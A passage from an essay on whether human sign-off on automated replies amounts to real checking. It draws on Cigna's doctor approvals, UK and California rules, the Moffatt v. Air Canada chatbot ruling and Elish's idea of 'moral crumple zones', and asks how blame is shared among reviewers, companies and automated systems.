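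Cigna's defence has some force, because a doctor may have nothing to add if a fixed list settles every case, just as no employee needs to think about which payment cards a shop accepts. But then the doctor's signature isn't evidence of a medical judgement. A patient could still have needed the test for a good reason missing from the list, and would have had to appeal to get anybody to consider it.

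### From "approved" to "checked"

A person's approval is evidence of checking only if the person read the reply, could find out whether it was right, had the authority to change it, and acted before it took effect. Cigna's doctors had the authority and acted before the refusals went out, but they reportedly neither read the files nor had time to learn anything from them. The insurance reviewer read her letter in time but may have had no power to change the refusal. A supervisor watching live chats reads each message too late to change it.

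Meeting these conditions shows only that the reviewer had a chance to check. The employee who approved the kettle refund met all four without looking anything up.

The laws differ on whether a reviewer must check the records behind a reply. The UK's draft criteria require attention to the data behind the decision, so approving a well-written letter isn't enough. California's exemption requires a person to read and review the reply, but doesn't specify whether that includes checking the patient's record. A company that wants evidence of checking could log which records each reviewer opened. That would be better evidence than how long the review took, because a reviewer can spend a minute on a draft while on the phone.

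### Who answers for the error

A company can be liable for a false reply that no person reviewed. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in that reply, didn't allow claims after travel.

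In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

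The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Still, the decision weakens the claim that nobody is accountable unless a person reviews the reply. If an employee had approved the chatbot's reply after five seconds, Moffatt's case against the airline would have been much the same, and the main effect of the approval would have been to give the airline an employee to blame.

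The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot switched itself off and left the pilots to handle a situation they hadn't been prepared for. Control was spread among designers, managers and machines, but the pilots received much of the blame.

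A nurse who approves 480 messages a day is in a similar position. The clinic chose the model, the number of messages and what appears on her screen, but her name is on the approval. Naito has the same worry about reviewers who have more and more text to check.

But removing her responsibility could make the review worse, because the risk of losing her licence gives a nurse a reason to refuse to approve messages at that pace. The clinic has to take her refusal seriously if it needs a licensed reviewer to avoid the disclaimer. Holding reviewers responsible works better for nurses than for contact-centre employees, who usually have no licence to protect and are easier to replace.

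Compensating the customer is also a separate matter from blaming the employee. The company can compensate the patient in every case, and an investigator can then ask whether the nurse had a real chance to find the error. It's fair to hold her partly responsible if she had a minute and the potassium result was on her screen. If the clinic's schedule allowed five seconds a message, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the schedule.
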